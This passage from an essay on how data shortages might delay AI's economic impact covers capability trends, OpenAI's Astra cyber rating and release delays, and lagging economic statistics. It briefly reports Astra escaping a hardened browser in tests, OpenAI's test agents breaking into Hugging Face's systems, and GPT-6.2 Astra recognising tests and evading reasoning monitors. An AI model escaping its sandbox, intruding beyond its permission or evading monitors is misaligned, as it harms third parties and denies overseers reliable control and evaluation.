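If AI needs 300 years of experience in each occupation, the timetable in Forethought's essay is feasible. If it needs 30,000 years, every occupation would have to supply 100,000 volunteers, and many don't have that many workers. If it needs 3 million years, recording people at work could not be the main source of data, and Patel and Reed would be right about the delay.

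Neither side knows yet which row applies. Forethought admits that it is unclear how much more efficiently language models learn in training than they used to. Kim and colleagues estimated a fivefold saving, which is useful for stretching a supply of text but small compared with a gap of several orders of magnitude.

More recording also can't shorten the wait for results. If a business decision takes five years to succeed or fail, recording the work of 100,000 people instead of ten won't reveal the outcome any sooner. Both sides mostly accept delays of this kind. An AI might have to wait 60 years to find out which medicines slow ageing, for example. Transformer concludes that the two sides disagree mainly about timing, with one expecting the world to start changing within months of automated AI research and the other after perhaps five years, 20 years or longer.

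### The capability trend since 2024

Progress since López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente published their argument offers a partial test of it. OpenAI's o1, released in the same month, December 2024, scores 142.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162.5, with a 90 per cent interval from 159 to 166 (Epoch AI). The rise between them is about 13 points a year, or 15 if measured from GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year, and a separate Epoch AI analysis found about 15 since April 2024, compared with 8 before.

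The units are arbitrary. Globaia, a website that charts the index, explains that the scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and that only the distance between models is meaningful. A rise of 14 points a year is about 70 per cent of the distance between those two models.

So the data paradox did not stop progress or slow it below its earlier rate. Data may still have been a constraint, because progress might have been faster with more of them. In the worked example with the refitted Chinchilla constants, a hundred times the compute lowered the loss even when the text stayed fixed, but by about a quarter less than when the text grew with the model. A chart of only the models trained on the fixed text would show the improvement but not the shortfall.

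Forethought believes that something like this happened in 2025. In its view, progress was slower than it would have been with more high-quality internet text, but reinforcement learning and other new techniques kept up the overall pace. More compute also helped. The amount used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. The index can't separate these influences.

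It also averages over many tests, so it could hide slow progress where training data are missing. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures and found it in all except an index based on WeirdML V2, which allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Progress there may not have sped up because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that setting, which would be consistent with gaps in training coverage slowing progress. But there was only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed an acceleration.

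The trend also ends before the shortage of text should be at its worst. Villalobos and colleagues did not expect a training run to need the whole effective stock until 2028, so they would also have predicted rapid progress up to 2026. In a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch AI examined possible limits on compute, power and data up to 2030 and judged that each could probably be overcome.

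Past forecasts give some reason for caution, both about predicting that an obstacle will delay progress and about assuming that it will be overcome. In 2023 The Gradient quoted an industry analysis that called another tenfold increase in training compute "not practical". At fivefold growth a year, a tenfold increase takes less than a year and a half. Developers overcame that obstacle by spending more money, but the self-driving forecasts did not come true despite decades of investment.

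### Unnoticed abilities and the pace of building

A developer can build an ability into a model without noticing it. Training adjusts the model's parameters in the same way whether or not anyone tests the result. DeepSeek's base model could correct itself before researchers looked for the behaviour. Failing to notice an ability could even speed up development, because nobody would take precautions against it.

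Difficulty in detecting new abilities can delay their use, since nobody will pay for a skill they don't know a model has. The delay is probably shorter for a widely used product, because millions of people try it on their own problems.

Doubt about an ability can cause a longer delay if a company has to rule the ability out before releasing a model. Even a long run of failures at a dangerous task doesn't prove that the model can't do it, so the company must keep testing, and poor tests lengthen the wait. Poor tests shorten the wait if the company holds a model back only on proof of danger, because it can release the model while the danger is unproven.

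### OpenAI's doubts about Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires models whose dangerous abilities reach the High level to have adequate safeguards before release. Models that reach the Critical level must also have them during development, so doubt about whether a model has reached that level can slow development too.

In computer security, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it "cannot rule out" this level for Astra, which was then unreleased. It paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

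The doubt lasted less than four weeks. Astra scored 100 per cent on a benchmark of known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the flaws had been in Astra's training data. It built a new test from 20 newer flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, the model also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and said the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced a broad release.

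Part of that delay came from a security incident rather than from doubt about what Astra could do. In July, agents in an OpenAI security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and did not restart one large run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and the early evidence on Astra as reasons for its caution. Outsiders can't tell how much either one delayed the model's release.

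OpenAI still restricted the use of Astra after it knew about the model's cyber ability, and better tests would not have removed the reason for the limits. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work at first. OpenAI planned to extend access to more defenders later. It also warned that its safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security (OpenAI).

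Later releases followed the same pattern. In early November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for security professionals, but only for users and organisations it had approved, according to Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber*. GPT-6.2 Astra came out later that month. In OpenAI's test on recently disclosed browser flaws, it ran code of its choice in 53.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Yet OpenAI acknowledges that the new model is less useful for permitted security work because its default restrictions are tighter (Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026)).

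OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company's safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases", and gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company held back. Still, GPT-6.2 Astra came out about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, and it was the first model that OpenAI released to the public after rating it High for self-improvement, the ability to contribute to AI research. Precaution has so far delayed releases by weeks or months, and a delay at one company delays the technology as a whole only if its competitors wait too.

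Doubt about test results could cause longer delays in future. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than its predecessor did. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that in some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If testers trust their results less, a company that has to rule out a danger will need longer to do so.

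### Use across the economy

A gap in training data can hold back economic change by more than the size of the gap suggests. The Gradient imagines an economy that produces only essays and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times faster and does nothing for construction, the economy may only double in size, because people still want buildings. Suppose that AI speeds up a share s of all work 100-fold and that the economy needs every kind of work in fixed proportions. Output then grows by a factor of

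1/((1 − s) + s/100)

This gives 2 when s is half, about 9 when s is 90 per cent and about 50 when s is 99 per cent. Fixed proportions are an extreme assumption, since people can often replace expensive things with cheaper ones. But if models lack data for even a tenth of essential work, and that work has no good substitute, that gap could determine whether the change is on the scale of the industrial revolution.

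Missing data would cause only part of that gap. The Gradient cites housing, energy, transport and healthcare, which make up over a third of the American economy and combine difficult physical work with heavy regulation. Forethought limits its one-year estimate to competitive industries, so the two essays conflict less over these sectors than their titles suggest.

Economic change may also be well under way before it shows up in official figures. Coyle and Poquiz (2025) argue in *Making AI Count* that conventional statistics reveal a transformation "only with long lags", because statisticians must first update their categories, surveys and even concepts. Two British surveys found that about a fifth of firms were using or testing AI, but such surveys usually record whether a firm uses AI, not how much. National accounts also largely miss what households gain from free services. In 2025 ChatGPT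 had an estimated 400 million weekly users, of whom about 15.5 million paid for the standard plan.

Recorded output can even fall while people become better off. Suppose 1,000 people a year each pay a lawyer $500 for a simple letter, and a free chatbot then writes it equally well for 600 of them. Recorded spending on the letters falls from $500,000 to $200,000, although everyone still gets a letter. Coyle and Poquiz expect total output to recover eventually, perhaps after a period in which welfare and measured output diverge.

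Late statistics delay only the recognition of the transformation, not the transformation itself. This distinction disappears for anyone who defines transformative AI by its observed economic impact, as The Gradient does, and looks for that impact in productivity growth. By that definition, AI could reorganise much of the economy before it counts as transformative.

Coyle and Poquiz compare the problem to the arrival of steam power. If tables of what each industry buys and sells had existed then, they would have shown more steam engines going in and more cotton coming out, but not the factory system. Statisticians would have had to count factories and urban textile workers to see it. For AI, Coyle and Poquiz suggest tracking how long firms take to produce things and how workers divide their time among tasks.
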